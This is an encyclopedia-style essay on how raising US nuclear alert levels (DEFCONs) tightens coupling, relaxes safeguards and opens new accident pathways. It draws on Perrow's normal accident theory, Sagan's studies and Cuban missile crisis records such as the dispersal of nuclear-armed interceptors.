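# How raising nuclear alert levels creates new ways for accidents to happen

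## Alert levels and the theory of normal accidents

An alert level is an ordered state of readiness that sets how quickly a military force can act and which measures it takes. Nuclear-armed states keep much of their force below full readiness in ordinary times and raise the level when they fear an attack. Crews then load more bombers, stay close to them and prepare to leave at short notice. Since the 1980s some scholars of organisations have argued that raising the level, though meant to protect the country, also makes nuclear accidents more likely and makes possible some that could not happen on an ordinary day. The main work is by Scott Sagan, an American political scientist who drew on declassified US military records. He built on a theory of accidents by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had set out to explain what went wrong at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979.

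### Why states raise the alert level

The oldest purpose of an alert is to help a force survive an attack. A bomber on the ground without fuel, weapons or crew is an easy target, and an adversary who could destroy a whole force that way has less reason to fear it. For much of the Cold War, US bombers stood on "strip alert", armed and able to take off within fifteen minutes. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* explains that this raised the chance that enough of the force would survive an attack to strike back. The same preparations also shorten the time between an order and its execution, which helps if warning of an attack comes late.

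*Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) describes how US leaders also used alerts as diplomatic signals from the 1950s on. In October 1973, when the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops into the Arab-Israeli war, Henry Kissinger and the National Security Council raised the alert level of US forces as a warning. Four years earlier, President Nixon had secretly ordered nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness, hoping that Soviet leaders would notice, worry, and press North Vietnam to negotiate. They did not help, and Burr and Kimball suspect that they found the alert pointless or not credible, since there was no crisis between the two countries to explain it. The episode suggests that an alert mild enough to carry little danger may also be too mild to impress anyone.

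The United States had no common scale of alert levels until 1959. Each military command had its own readiness conditions. The historical summary for the second half of 1959 from NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, records the worry that so many differing directives could cause "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, approved a single scale of defence readiness conditions, or DEFCONs, on 25 August 1959, and it took effect on 1 November. In a memo quoted in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), they called uniform, progressive readiness essential to "timely, accurate and clear direction of commands". Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* traces the change to communication mix-ups during an air defence exercise called Top Hand.

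Lower DEFCON numbers mean higher readiness, from DEFCON 5 in normal peacetime to DEFCON 1 at maximum readiness. NORAD kept its own conditions for the time being and drew up a table to translate between the two systems. The table shows what had worried the Joint Chiefs, since "Increased Readiness" at NORAD could mean either DEFCON 3 or DEFCON 2, depending on the condition number that followed it.

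| Uniform level | NORAD's own condition in 1959 | Code word in exercises |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Normal Readiness | Fade Out |
| DEFCON 4 | Normal Readiness, with increased intelligence watch | Double Take |
| DEFCON 3 | Increased Readiness, Conditions 1 and 2 | Round House |
| DEFCON 2 | Increased Readiness, Conditions 3 and 4 | Fast Pace |
| DEFCON 1 | Maximum Readiness (Air Defense Readiness) | Cocked Pistol |

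Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US Air Force command that ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, spent much of the Cold War at DEFCON 4. According to Smithsonian magazine, the United States is known to have raised its alert level worldwide four times: in May 1960, after a summit in Paris collapsed over the Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane; in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis; in October 1973; and on 11 September 2001. Each time the worldwide level rose only to DEFCON 3, though SAC alone went to DEFCON 2 during the Cuban crisis. Commanders have also called at least a dozen more limited alerts, for single regions or units. These cases provide little evidence for judging how dangerous alerts are, and much of the argument in this field is about what can be inferred from them.

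### The always/never problem

Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never to detonate or be moved without such an order. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan described what it demanded of the US military. Commanders had to be able to hit an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, every day of the year, whether the United States had struck first or had already suffered a nuclear attack. They had to do this for decades without a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use. Sagan thought the task was, taken literally, impossible.

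A military cannot simply maximise both safety and readiness, because many measures trade one against the other. A lock that opens only with a code from the capital will stop a rogue or mistaken launch, but it will also stop a proper one if the enemy has already destroyed the capital. Giving commanders launch authority in advance removes that weakness but puts more people in a position to start a nuclear war by mistake. Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that states which delegate this authority early in a crisis endanger the stability between them and their rivals. Burying leaders and weapons deep underground helps them survive but, as The Nation points out, makes it harder for the leaders to command anything. Not every measure involves such a trade. A warhead that stays inert in a fire, for example, improves safety and barely reduces readiness.

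When tensions are low, a surprise attack is improbable, so a state can keep weapons in storage, spread out maintenance and take its time over checks. In a crisis, losing the force seems much more likely, and leaders raise the alert level to be more certain that the weapons will "always" work. Whether this weakens the assurance that they will "never" go off by accident depends on how accidents happen in such systems. Sagan used Perrow's work to answer that question.

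### Perrow's account of Three Mile Island

In March 1979 more than half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Perrow wrote a paper on the plant's organisation for the presidential commission on the accident. While writing it, he found no coherent theory of accidents in either engineering or social science, so he wrote one.

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made things worse. The whole core might have melted if a newcomer to the control room hadn't seen, about two hours in, what the others had missed.

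Investigators blamed the operators, but Perrow thought nobody in that room could have known what was going on, because the designers themselves had not imagined it. He attributed the accident to two properties of the plant.

Perrow called the first interactive complexity, meaning that the parts of the system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999), the book in which he set out the theory, gives an example from shipping. The tanker Dauntless Colocotronis grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, which tore a small gash in its bottom where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, grew thinner in the heat, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. The cargo and the engine were close enough together to interact, although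 no designer had linked them. Such links can also come from components that serve several purposes at once, feedback loops, and instruments that show the state of a system only indirectly.

Perrow counted links as complex if nobody intended them, or if designers intended them but people forget them because they rarely use them. The second kind matters for alerts because a war plan that a unit has rehearsed in parts and carried out in full once in ten years consists largely of such links.

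The other property is tight coupling, the lack of time, slack or buffers, so that one failure spreads before anyone can stop it. In a tightly coupled system, the steps must follow a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there are few spare people or supplies. If something breaks, the only remedies are those designed in beforehand. A university is loosely coupled. If a professor falls ill, somebody else teaches the class, or the class waits a week. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but these do little harm because there is time to sort them out. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple and visible ways, so engineers know what is happening when it fails.

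Perrow expected accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings. Engineers add safeguards, but only against combinations of failures they have thought of. A complex system has too many combinations to foresee, so now and then two or three small faults combine in a way that gets past the safeguards and baffles the operators. In a loosely coupled system, the operators can stop and work out what has happened, but in a tightly coupled one they cannot, and the failure spreads. Trying harder reduces the number of faults but does not eliminate unforeseen combinations. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they belong to the nature of the system. They are rare, and he wrote that the word was "not a statement of frequency".

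More safeguards do not always help. Each one adds parts and connections, and Perrow argued that precautions can therefore create new kinds of accident. He also saw no clear way to combine central and local control in systems that need both. Tight coupling requires central control, because only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system and there is no time to consult, while complexity requires local control, because only the people near a small fault can understand it. The dispute over delegating nuclear authority closely resembles this dilemma.

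Nuclear forces have connections of this type. In 1959 NORAD and SAC examined what would happen at bases where NORAD's interceptors and SAC's bombers shared a runway. Some bases had written agreements about who took off first, some had verbal ones and some had none, and the agreements were inconsistent with one another. SAC concluded that in a real alert its first wave would take off without trouble but later waves might run into conflicts. On 11 September 2001, according to Bruce Blair, a nuclear security scholar and former missile launch officer quoted in Smithsonian magazine, officials chose DEFCON 3 mainly because it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. They knew it did not suit an attack by hijacked airliners. The order also put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert, because the plans for guarding gates and for readying nuclear forces were in the same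 package.

The theory is hard to refute because it holds that accidents are inevitable but rare, which is consistent with both a long run without accidents and a disaster. Perrow also conceded that the best-known disasters of the following years, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, were not normal accidents but the result of large, avoidable mistakes. If most catastrophes have ordinary causes, it is unclear how much the theory explains. Part of Perrow's reply was that a catastrophe requires so many conditions to coincide that we should expect few catastrophes of either kind. He noted that after Bhopal the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have done the same harm, but the other necessary conditions were absent each time. On that view, researchers should study near-disasters, as Sagan did.

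### Sagan's two studies

Sagan's *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, published in *International Security* in 1985, is about using alerts to manage a crisis. The United States had by then raised its worldwide DEFCON level three times, in 1960, 1962 and 1973. The always/never problem is most acute in an alert, because leaders want to be ready and to send a message, but their order sets thousands of people and machines in motion, and leaders cannot supervise them all.

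Sagan's 1993 book was more ambitious. Scholars and officials had concluded from the apparently excellent safety record of nuclear weapons that arsenals could go on serving as a secure deterrent. Sagan asked whether the record justified that confidence, and searched formerly classified archives for close calls, events that moved towards disaster before something stopped them. In a review, Blair called the book by far the most painstaking study of nuclear weapons safety anyone had written.

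Sagan's book tests two theories against the same cases: Perrow's normal accident theory and high-reliability theory, which holds that well-designed organisations can run hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents. If high-reliability theory is right, the archives should show backup systems catching errors, training holding up under strain, and the organisation learning from its mistakes. If Perrow is right, they should show small faults combining in strange ways, safety devices causing trouble of their own, and the same errors recurring years later.

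Andy Robertson's review of *The Limits of Safety* lists the main cases: the Cuban missile crisis, the NORAD warning system, and the crash of a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland. Sagan used later events, such as the 1973 alert, to check whether anyone had learned from the earlier ones. He also chose to study the US nuclear command because it should have favored high-reliability theory, which he ended up rejecting. The command had money, discipline, isolation from civilian life and a very strong reason to avoid accidents. If the theory failed there, it would be hard to defend elsewhere.

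Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, and he added two factors to it, both of which Perrow welcomed. The first was that people in large organisations have a limited capacity to process what is happening around them. The second was that groups inside these organisations pursued their own interests, which led them to train badly, hide errors and draw the wrong lessons. Sagan did not think the officers were incompetent. He judged that they had done better than anyone should have expected, although worse than the public knew.

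Two features of Sagan's study limit what it can tell us about alerts. First, it mixes raised alerts with routine operations. The Cuban crisis and 1973 involved a raised alert level, but the Thule bomber crashed in January 1968 while flying a routine airborne alert mission, with no crisis under way. The crash is good evidence that nuclear operations have accidents, but not that raising the alert level adds to them. Second, Sagan searched for things that went wrong, and an alert during which nothing happened leaves few traces in an archive of mishaps. Perrow himself complained that accident investigators blame the conditions they find at the site without visiting places that had the same conditions and no accident. Close calls are also ambiguous, because something stopped them from becoming accidents, and it takes detailed work on each case to tell whether that was the organisation or luck.

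### Three claims about alerts

Put in Perrow's terms, Sagan's finding about alerts comes apart into three claims. They are easy to run together, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that an alert tightens coupling. Forces that could take hours to respond must respond in minutes, spare crews and aircraft are put to use, and a delay that would have been harmless before the alert now holds up a launch. Testing this claim requires knowing what units do at each alert level and how much slack is left.

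The safeguards claim is that an alert loosens the devices, rules and checks that prevent accidental or unauthorised use. Blair told Smithsonian magazine that when the DEFCON 3 order reached his underground launch centre in Montana in 1973, each officer took his launch key and authentication card out of a safe and laid them on the console. They stayed there for the rest of the alert. This saved a little time and guarded against an officer forgetting the combination of his padlock. It supported "always" but slightly weakened "never". Testing the claim requires evidence from rules and equipment about which protections were removed, at what alert level, and whether others replaced them.

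The new-pathways claim is that an alert creates accident pathways that do not exist in peacetime. An accident pathway is a sequence of events leading from a first fault to serious harm, and some of these sequences include a step that can happen only during an alert. For example, according to NORAD, the Joint Chiefs gave permission in December 1959 for interceptors in Alaska to fly with nuclear air-to-air rockets under Increased Readiness. An interceptor can crash with a nuclear rocket on board, or fire one at the wrong aircraft, only if it is allowed to take off with one.

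A stranger case, from Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire in 1973, rests on one pilot's later recollection, retold in Smithsonian magazine. The pilot, Ed MacNeil, and his navigator were preparing an extra FB-111A bomber for alert duty. At seven in the morning they received the folders with their secret war orders. Until the bomber was formally on alert, with guards around it, nobody could hold such a folder without another officer as escort. The FB-111A had a crew of two, so each man had to keep the other in sight until half past six that evening, and neither could sleep. They had slept less than two hours in the previous 36, the weather was poor, and the aircraft was heavier than MacNeil had ever flown it. Had the crisis grown worse, the next step could well have been to fly some of the bombers to another base. The order to disperse never came, but the security rule, the small crew and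 the half-prepared bomber had together left the pilot exhausted, which could happen only because the base was rushing to ready additional aircraft.

This is the strongest of the claims, and a little notation shows why. While accidents are rare, the chance of a serious one on a given day is close to the sum of the chances along each separate pathway. In peacetime that is

R₀ = Σ pᵢ

where i runs over the pathways that ordinary operations allow. During an alert it becomes

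R₁ = Σ pᵢ′ + Σ qⱼ

where pᵢ′ is the new chance of an accident along an old pathway, and j runs over the pathways that only the alert has opened. The coupling and safeguards claims both amount to saying that pᵢ′ is larger than pᵢ. There is an obvious answer to that. People are more careful in a crisis, senior officers are present, and nobody is bored. Extra care might cancel out the lost time and the missing locks, or more than cancel them, and it would take good data to find out.

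Extra care is less effective against the risks in the second sum. It can make the qⱼ smaller, but they were zero in peacetime, so any remaining risk is new. We can't estimate the qⱼ from a long record of safe peacetime operation, because these pathways were never open during that time. Engineers also can't easily remove the pathways by testing, because an exercise reproduces some of an alert, but usually not all of it at once, at every base, with live weapons and frightened people.

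The new-pathways claim does not by itself prove that R₁ is greater than R₀. If vigilance reduced the old risks by more than the new pathways added, an alert would be safer than an ordinary day. That seems unlikely, but the theory does not exclude it. The claim can be tested fairly cleanly by asking, for any close call during an alert, whether the same sequence could have happened without the alert. If it could, the case belongs with Thule as evidence about nuclear operations in general. If it could not, a single well-documented case is enough to show that such pathways exist, though not how often events follow them.

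## What each step up in alert does to the force

The claim that alerts tighten coupling is the easiest of the three to check, because military units write down what they must do at each alert level. In 2019 the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that gets government records declassified, published a checklist that one SAC wing had used in September 1964. The wing, at Forbes Air Force Base in Kansas, flew RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft and had nine Atlas intercontinental missiles. The Archive's article, *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War*, calls the checklist the first full disclosure of SAC's operations at the various DEFCON levels. A checklist records only what units were supposed to do, and the best evidence of what they did comes from October 1962, when SAC went to DEFCON 2 during the Cuban missile crisis.

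### From DEFCON 5 to DEFCON 3

At DEFCON 4, its usual level, SAC did extra intelligence work, tightened security and made some preparations for a higher alert. From July 1961 it kept half its bombers and tankers on ground alert, according to its official history of alert operations (Strategic Air Command, 1991). The other half was a reserve, which left aircraft free for maintenance and training, let crews take leave, and provided replacements when alert bombers broke down. This reserve is a buffer in Perrow's terms, and each step up in alert uses some of it.

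At DEFCON 3 each base assembled its battle staff, tightened security and prepared its dispersal plans. Aircraft had to stay within four hours' flying time of home. Airborne command posts took off so that someone could still direct the force if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Technicians worked around the clock on missiles that were under repair or otherwise off alert.

This step mainly reduces the time available for maintenance. A missile that is already off alert can wait for a spare part or a second opinion, but not if the base needs it by morning. Submarine crews faced the same pressure. Robert Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes the commander of a missile submarine on patrol in October 1962. The commander said that when the alert level rose on 22 October, two other missile submarines were at the base at Holy Loch in Scotland with pumps, motors, electronics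 and weapons under repair. After work at "a frantic pace", both were at sea within 24 hours. The number of missile submarines on alert rose from three to seven. The commander mentions no botched repair, but the crews had lost most of the time in which they might have found one.

SAC had good reason to hurry. During the crisis the United States turned three space-tracking radars towards Cuba, and Time's *The Buildup for Cuba* reported that they would have given most SAC bases about 15 minutes' warning. That was just long enough for a bomber on ground alert to take off, but too short to ready a bomber in a hangar or a missile that was still in pieces.

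### DEFCON 2

DEFCON 2 extended readiness from half the force to all of it. The checklist called for "immediate generation of the SAC force", which meant preparing every bomber and missile that was not ready on an ordinary day. Everyone on leave came back, and crews for the first wave had to stay on base. Almost all flying stopped except for airborne alert missions, command posts and test aircraft. In October 1962 mechanics did just enough work on bombers under maintenance to make them flyable for a wartime mission. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Full Retaliatory Response* describes ground crews at one base filling fuel tanks, loading cannon ammunition and fitting take-off rockets, while the alert crews waited in a half-buried concrete shelter.

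According to William Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, SAC had 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles ready, with about 2,900 nuclear weapons, by 24 October, the day it went to DEFCON 2. About 65 nuclear-armed B-52s were in the air at any moment. The force kept growing for about ten more days, and Norris gives figures for SAC before the alert and at its peak.

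| SAC forces | 19 October 1962 | Peak in early November |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers ready | 653 | 1,479 |
| Missiles ready | 112 | 182 |
| Tankers ready | 358 | 1,003 |
| Nuclear weapons ready | 1,422 | about 2,950 |
| Airborne alert launches per day | 12 | 75 |

At DEFCON 2, SAC could launch 92.5 percent of its bombers and missiles within an hour. More than twice as many bombers were ready to take off as a few weeks before, and dozens were already in the air, where a Soviet attack on their bases could not reach them.

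To put every aircraft on alert, SAC used up its spare crews. It had planned for 1.8 crews per aircraft. With half the aircraft on alert, 3.6 crews could share the duty on each one, but with all of them on alert there were only 1.8. A crew that had spent about one week in four on alert would now have to spend more than half its time on it. Airborne alert was harder still. In a month SAC flew 2,088 of these missions, totaling 47,168 hours, or nearly 23 hours each. None crashed, but each flight tied up a crew for a day and depended on tankers arriving on time. In a 1959 test, SAC had used ten tankers to support five bombers in the air.

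On 12 November 1969, with many crews fighting in Vietnam, SAC had nobody to fly 66 of its bombers, 13 percent of those that a full alert in a crisis would have required.

At DEFCON 2, officers also handed crews their combat mission folders, which contained their routes and targets. A crew that has studied its folder on the ground will make fewer mistakes in the air and won't need to collect it when time is short. But the folder is no longer in a safe away from the aircraft, which removes one more separation between the crew and its war mission. At Pease in 1973, guarding the folders kept MacNeil and his navigator awake.

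At the missile sites, DEFCON 2 brought MINIMIZE, which banned all non-essential messages and closed the launch control sites to everyone except the crews. This freed the lines for urgent orders and kept outsiders away from the weapons. But it also restricted the routine messages from which a crew could learn that an odd reading at the next site was harmless, and it kept out specialists who could examine a fault. SAC could not have applied the rule strictly to its newest missiles in 1962 because, as Burr notes, contractors had to remain at the Minuteman sites to keep the missiles on alert. SAC also took over test missiles at Vandenberg in California and armed some of them.

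An alert changes a force less if the force is already close to fully ready. By the late 1960s SAC kept nearly all its missiles on alert every day, so going to DEFCON 3 in October 1973 can't have raised the share much. According to the National Security Archive, 99.5 percent of the missiles were on alert at that point. Tight coupling had become normal for them. An alert changed the bomber force much more, because SAC still had a large reserve of bombers to call up.

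### Dispersal and the timetable

Dispersal means spreading aircraft and weapons over more bases so that one attack cannot destroy them all. On 22 October 1962 the Joint Chiefs ordered SAC to disperse its B-47 bombers. The first left within two hours, and within a day all 183 had reached 32 military and civilian airfields. Some went to Memphis Airport. History in Pieces' *SAC B-47s Memphis Airport Cuban Missile Crisis* lists film of guards walking among the bombers there and ground crews at work.

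Dispersing the bombers loosens coupling in one respect. It protects them well against an attack because the enemy has more targets to hit. Fewer bombers queue for each runway, and a single blocked runway no longer holds up a whole wing. But orders have to reach every site, and the guards, mechanics and spare parts that served one base must now serve several, so each detachment has less to fall back on if something breaks. Combat-ready bombers are also closer to the public, since an airport like Memphis was not built to keep people away from them.

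In the Forbes wing's plan, each step had to follow closely on the one before. At "A-hour", when forces began to raise their readiness, eleven RB-47s were to move to Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. At "E-hour", when the war plan went into effect, dispersal would stop even if it was incomplete. The aircraft would take off from whichever of the two bases they were at, three for the Far East and eight for Europe, and meet their tankers at a set time. A half-hour delay on the ground, which hardly matters in training, could make an aircraft miss its tanker, and without fuel it could not complete its mission. This fits Perrow's definition of tight coupling, in which steps happen in a fixed order with no spare time between them.

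### DEFCON 1

At DEFCON 1, bomber and tanker crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. After receiving a coded message confirming the new level, they shut the engines down and stayed in their seats. Missile crews took their places at the launch consoles, and the generators that powered a launch came on line. At a further stage, DEFCON 1M, missile crews would count the missiles down to the "point of minimum hold", leaving only the last part of the launch sequence, and wait there for an order.

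This step saves the few minutes a crew needs to reach and start an aircraft, which matter a great deal when the warning may be 15 minutes or less. But those minutes also give somebody time to correct a mistake. If a wrong order reaches a crew in its shelter, headquarters can cancel it while the crew is still running to the bomber. By DEFCON 1, there is almost no time left to do this, and almost no distance between the crew and its weapons.

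Such readiness is hard to keep up. The checklist required commanders to hold their aircraft "cocked", ready to go at once, indefinitely, but people tire and machines wear out. In 1962 the number of ready missiles changed daily and even hourly, partly because of maintenance and the supply of liquid oxygen, which the Atlas and Titan missiles needed to burn their fuel. The United States is not known to have gone to DEFCON 1, so evidence about this step comes from plans and exercises. In July 1979 SAC rehearsed every phase of its part in the war plan short of nuclear war, but the crews knew that no attack was coming.

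In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, argued that US nuclear forces were already tightly coupled in peacetime because warning systems and weapons had become so closely connected. In 1980 a failed 46-cent computer chip produced a false warning of attack, and crews readied about a hundred B-52s for take-off. Yet NORAD dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982, because there were enough checks to stop an isolated error. Bracken expected a full alert to tighten the coupling further and remove some or all of those checks, which he said is what going on alert means.

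The 1964 checklist supports his claims about time and spare people. Its evidence on checks is more mixed, because an alert also brought more guards and closed launch sites to visitors. SAC's bombers also had a check that stayed in place after take-off.

### Positive control

Under positive control, a bomber that took off on a launch order could fly only as far as a set point, called its positive control or "fail-safe" point. It circled there until it received an attack order, which had to come from the Joint Chiefs. SAC used coded messages for these orders. "Red Dot 1" launched the bombers on daily alert, "Red Dot 2" launched those that crews had since made ready, and "Red Dot 3" launched everything, including the last reserves. Only "Red Dot 4" allowed bombers to go on to their targets.

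Under this arrangement, a bomber that receives no attack order circles instead of attacking, even if someone launched it by mistake or its radio has failed. SAC could therefore launch its bombers on an uncertain warning, save them from destruction on the ground, and leave the decision about war for later. This helps with both sides of the always/never problem. In Perrow's terms, it adds a buffer between launch and attack just when most other buffers are disappearing.

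The buffer lasts only as long as the bombers have the fuel and tankers to keep circling. Red Dot 4 both sent the bombers on and launched the missiles, which could not wait in flight or be recalled. The Archive's article also suggests that in a surprise attack SAC could have sent Red Dot 4 immediately, in which case the bombers would have flown to their targets without circling first.

Positive control also requires someone alive and able to send the second order. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC in 1962, liked to say that "without communications, all I command is my desk". SAC had an underground command post in Nebraska, and from February 1961 it kept a general in the air at all times aboard an aircraft called Looking Glass, ready to take over if the headquarters were destroyed. But that general still needed the authority to order an attack. If only the president could give that order,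 an enemy who killed him quickly enough might leave the whole force circling without an order to attack.

### Authority delegated in advance

President Eisenhower gave the military some advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces the decisions. In 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In late 1959 he approved instructions letting the heads of SAC and of the European and Atlantic commands use nuclear weapons without his order if an emergency left no time to ask him or made it impossible to reach him.

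On paper, the conditions for using this authority were strict. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* describes a case in which a nuclear attack on the United States has occurred, officers have confirmed it through procedures approved by the president, and nobody can communicate with the Joint Chiefs. William Burr (2001) explains in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that the general instructions also covered a major assault on large US forces abroad, and did not clearly require that assault to be nuclear. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower tightened the wording several times because he did not want anyone to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

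In January 1961 the White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions allowing this in place, and they were in force throughout the Cuban crisis.

Because the instructions applied every day, commanders already had delegated authority before an alert, but an alert can make them more likely to use it by mistake. In January 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told other officials he was worried that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear launch or explosion for an all-out attack. For that to lead to war, the commander would also have to lose contact with Washington or believe there was no time to ask. This combination is very unlikely on a quiet day. During an alert, however, there are more armed weapons in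 more places, communication lines are busier, and commanders are expecting an attack. They might then mistake an explosion at an airfield and a dead telephone line for the start of a war.

The requirement to confirm an attack was meant to prevent this mistake, and Eisenhower trusted his commanders to respect it. McNamara was less sure and concluded that only the president should decide to launch in response to an apparent attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, and Johnson did. Six months later, the Forbes wing's checklist included a coded message to tell crews about a change involving SAC's commander under the delegation arrangements.

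## Safeguards relaxed or bypassed during alerts

Eisenhower's instructions loosened control through an exception written in advance. Many safeguards have such exceptions, which take effect at a certain alert level or in an emergency. US rules on autonomous weapons similarly allow waivers for urgent military need. Safeguards can also fail during an alert because people break a rule to meet a deadline they would otherwise miss, or because a weapon enters service before its safeguards are finished.

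When a rule includes an exception for alerts, whoever writes it can weigh the danger in peacetime, and the exception normally ends when the alert does. People who improvise during an alert do so in a hurry and may later prefer not to talk about it. If safeguards are unfinished, people can end up with less safety without deciding to accept it, simply by going ahead without waiting. In October 1962 these failures often overlapped.

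### Nuclear-armed fighters over the United States

In the early 1960s US fighters carried nuclear weapons for use against Soviet bombers. Air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the US nuclear arsenal in 1961, according to the National Security Archive's summary of a book by the historian Christopher Bright. From early 1962 fighter squadrons kept about a third of their aircraft on 15-minute alert with nuclear weapons loaded, but these aircraft stayed on the ground. Air Force safety rules banned flying with the MB-1, an unguided nuclear rocket, until DEFCON 1, and with the GAR-11, a nuclear missile, until DEFCON 3.

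On 22 October 1962, a few hours before President Kennedy told the country about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Continental Air Defense Command, the US part of NORAD, ordered fighters to disperse with their nuclear weapons on board. According to *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history written soon afterwards by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, 161 aircraft from 28 squadrons flew to 16 other bases. Nobody had ordered such a flight before at Air Defense Command, the Air Force command that owned the fighters. One dispersal plan was meant to let at least half the force survive the first Soviet missile attack, according to Air Defense Command's *Interceptor Dispersal*.

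The dispersal order came at DEFCON 5. The Continental Air Defense Command had raised the readiness of its weapons that morning on a separate scale, which ran from Alpha to Delta, without changing the DEFCON. The safety rules depended only on the DEFCON, so they still prohibited the flights. The move to DEFCON 3, between three and four hours later, lifted the ban only for aircraft carrying the GAR-11. Seven F-102s at Travis in California took off 49 minutes after the change and complied with the rules. The 130 F-101s and F-106s in the dispersal used the MB-1, which the rules allowed on flights only at DEFCON 1.

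Some officers noticed that the order conflicted with the safety rule. In the Pacific Northwest, an air division's director of operations thought headquarters had made a mistake and called back, but got the same order. In California, the vice commander of another division, Colonel John Weltman, also asked for clarification before the aircraft left. McMullen and colleagues record that the Joint Chiefs approved some later flights with nuclear weapons, but mention no approval for this first dispersal. A senior commander had overridden the safety rule before its exception applied, and the officers who questioned the order carried it out.

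The fighters in Weltman's division took off without safety pins in their weapons. The division's nuclear safety officer wrote afterwards that a pilot could have caused a full nuclear detonation "by an inadvertent act", though he did not say how likely that was. Staff at the division heard F-101s taking off and wondered whether radar had detected incoming missiles. If a weapon had exploded on the way to Oregon or Arizona, they could easily have mistaken it for the start of an attack.

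At Hulman Field in Indiana, one of the dispersing F-106s ran into the safety barrier on landing and suffered minor damage. The runway was short and in poor condition, there was a strong crosswind, and the aircraft's braking parachute failed. Before the crisis, such a landing would not have involved a nuclear weapon, so the dispersal created a new way for an accident to involve one.

### Fields without guards or storage

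Air Defense Command had planned to develop its dispersal bases in three phases, with bases rearming fighters with nuclear weapons only in the third. When the crisis began, many had barely reached the first phase, which required only that a base refuel fighters and launch them again within two hours. Only one of the four bases that the California division used could store or maintain nuclear weapons. Siskiyou County Airport had little that the Air Force could use except a runway and a converted dental van.

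At Williams Air Force Base in Arizona, civilian contractors refuelled the aircraft. One of them pumped fuel out of a fighter instead of into it, overfilled his truck and spilled at least 15 or 20 gallons. He was about to start the truck's engine when several people grabbed him by the collar and pulled him out of the cab. The officer who told the story called the aircraft "hot-loaded", meaning they carried live weapons. The fire engines were close by, and nothing caught fire.

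Guards were scarce too, and the parking area at Hulman lay beside a main highway. On 26 October, 84 air policemen and five trained stand-ins were guarding about 45 fighters at the dispersal bases of a division in the Midwest. Elsewhere, mechanics stood guard, supervised by trained police. The maintenance chief of one Midwestern wing complained about losing people to guard duty. Good maintenance also prevents accidents, so commanders were strengthening one safeguard by taking people from another.

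No one attacked or stole a weapon, and Air Force inspectors who visited the Midwestern bases in mid-November found nothing wrong with how crews handled the weapons. A spark might have been enough to ignite the spill at Williams, while a saboteur would have had to learn where the fighters were, get past the guards, and damage a weapon or set it on fire.

### Waivers and the ejection cartridges

Commanders also relaxed many smaller rules. McMullen and colleagues record several of these waivers, which were authorised exceptions and not local inventions.

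| Peacetime rule | Change during the crisis | Who issued it |
|---|---|---|
| Use each cartridge for ejecting a nuclear weapon only once | Up to ten uses, or one year for another type | 25th Air Division (Pacific Northwest), 23 October |
| Operating and safety limits on F-101s, F-102s and F-106s | Division commanders may waive them at DEFCON 3 or higher | Air Defense Command, 26 October |
| Safety criteria for high explosives | Local commanders may waive them for 72 hours in an emergency | Air Defense Command, 26 October |
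| Limits on flying with external fuel tanks | All lifted | 26th Air Division (Northeast), 30 October |

Some of these changes probably did little harm. For example, the one-use limit on cartridges was stricter than the Air Force's technical instructions, and waiving it only restored the standard in those instructions. Other changes were hard to carry out. When headquarters lifted peacetime flying limits, staff in the Northwest found that so many restrictions had piled up that it would take a major project to work out which ones no longer applied. They still had not finished long after the crisis ended.

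On 8 November an F-101 burned at Wurtsmith Air Force Base in Michigan after the cap on an external tank failed and fuel got into the air intake. McMullen and colleagues do not connect the fire with the waiver on external tanks, and the two may be unrelated.

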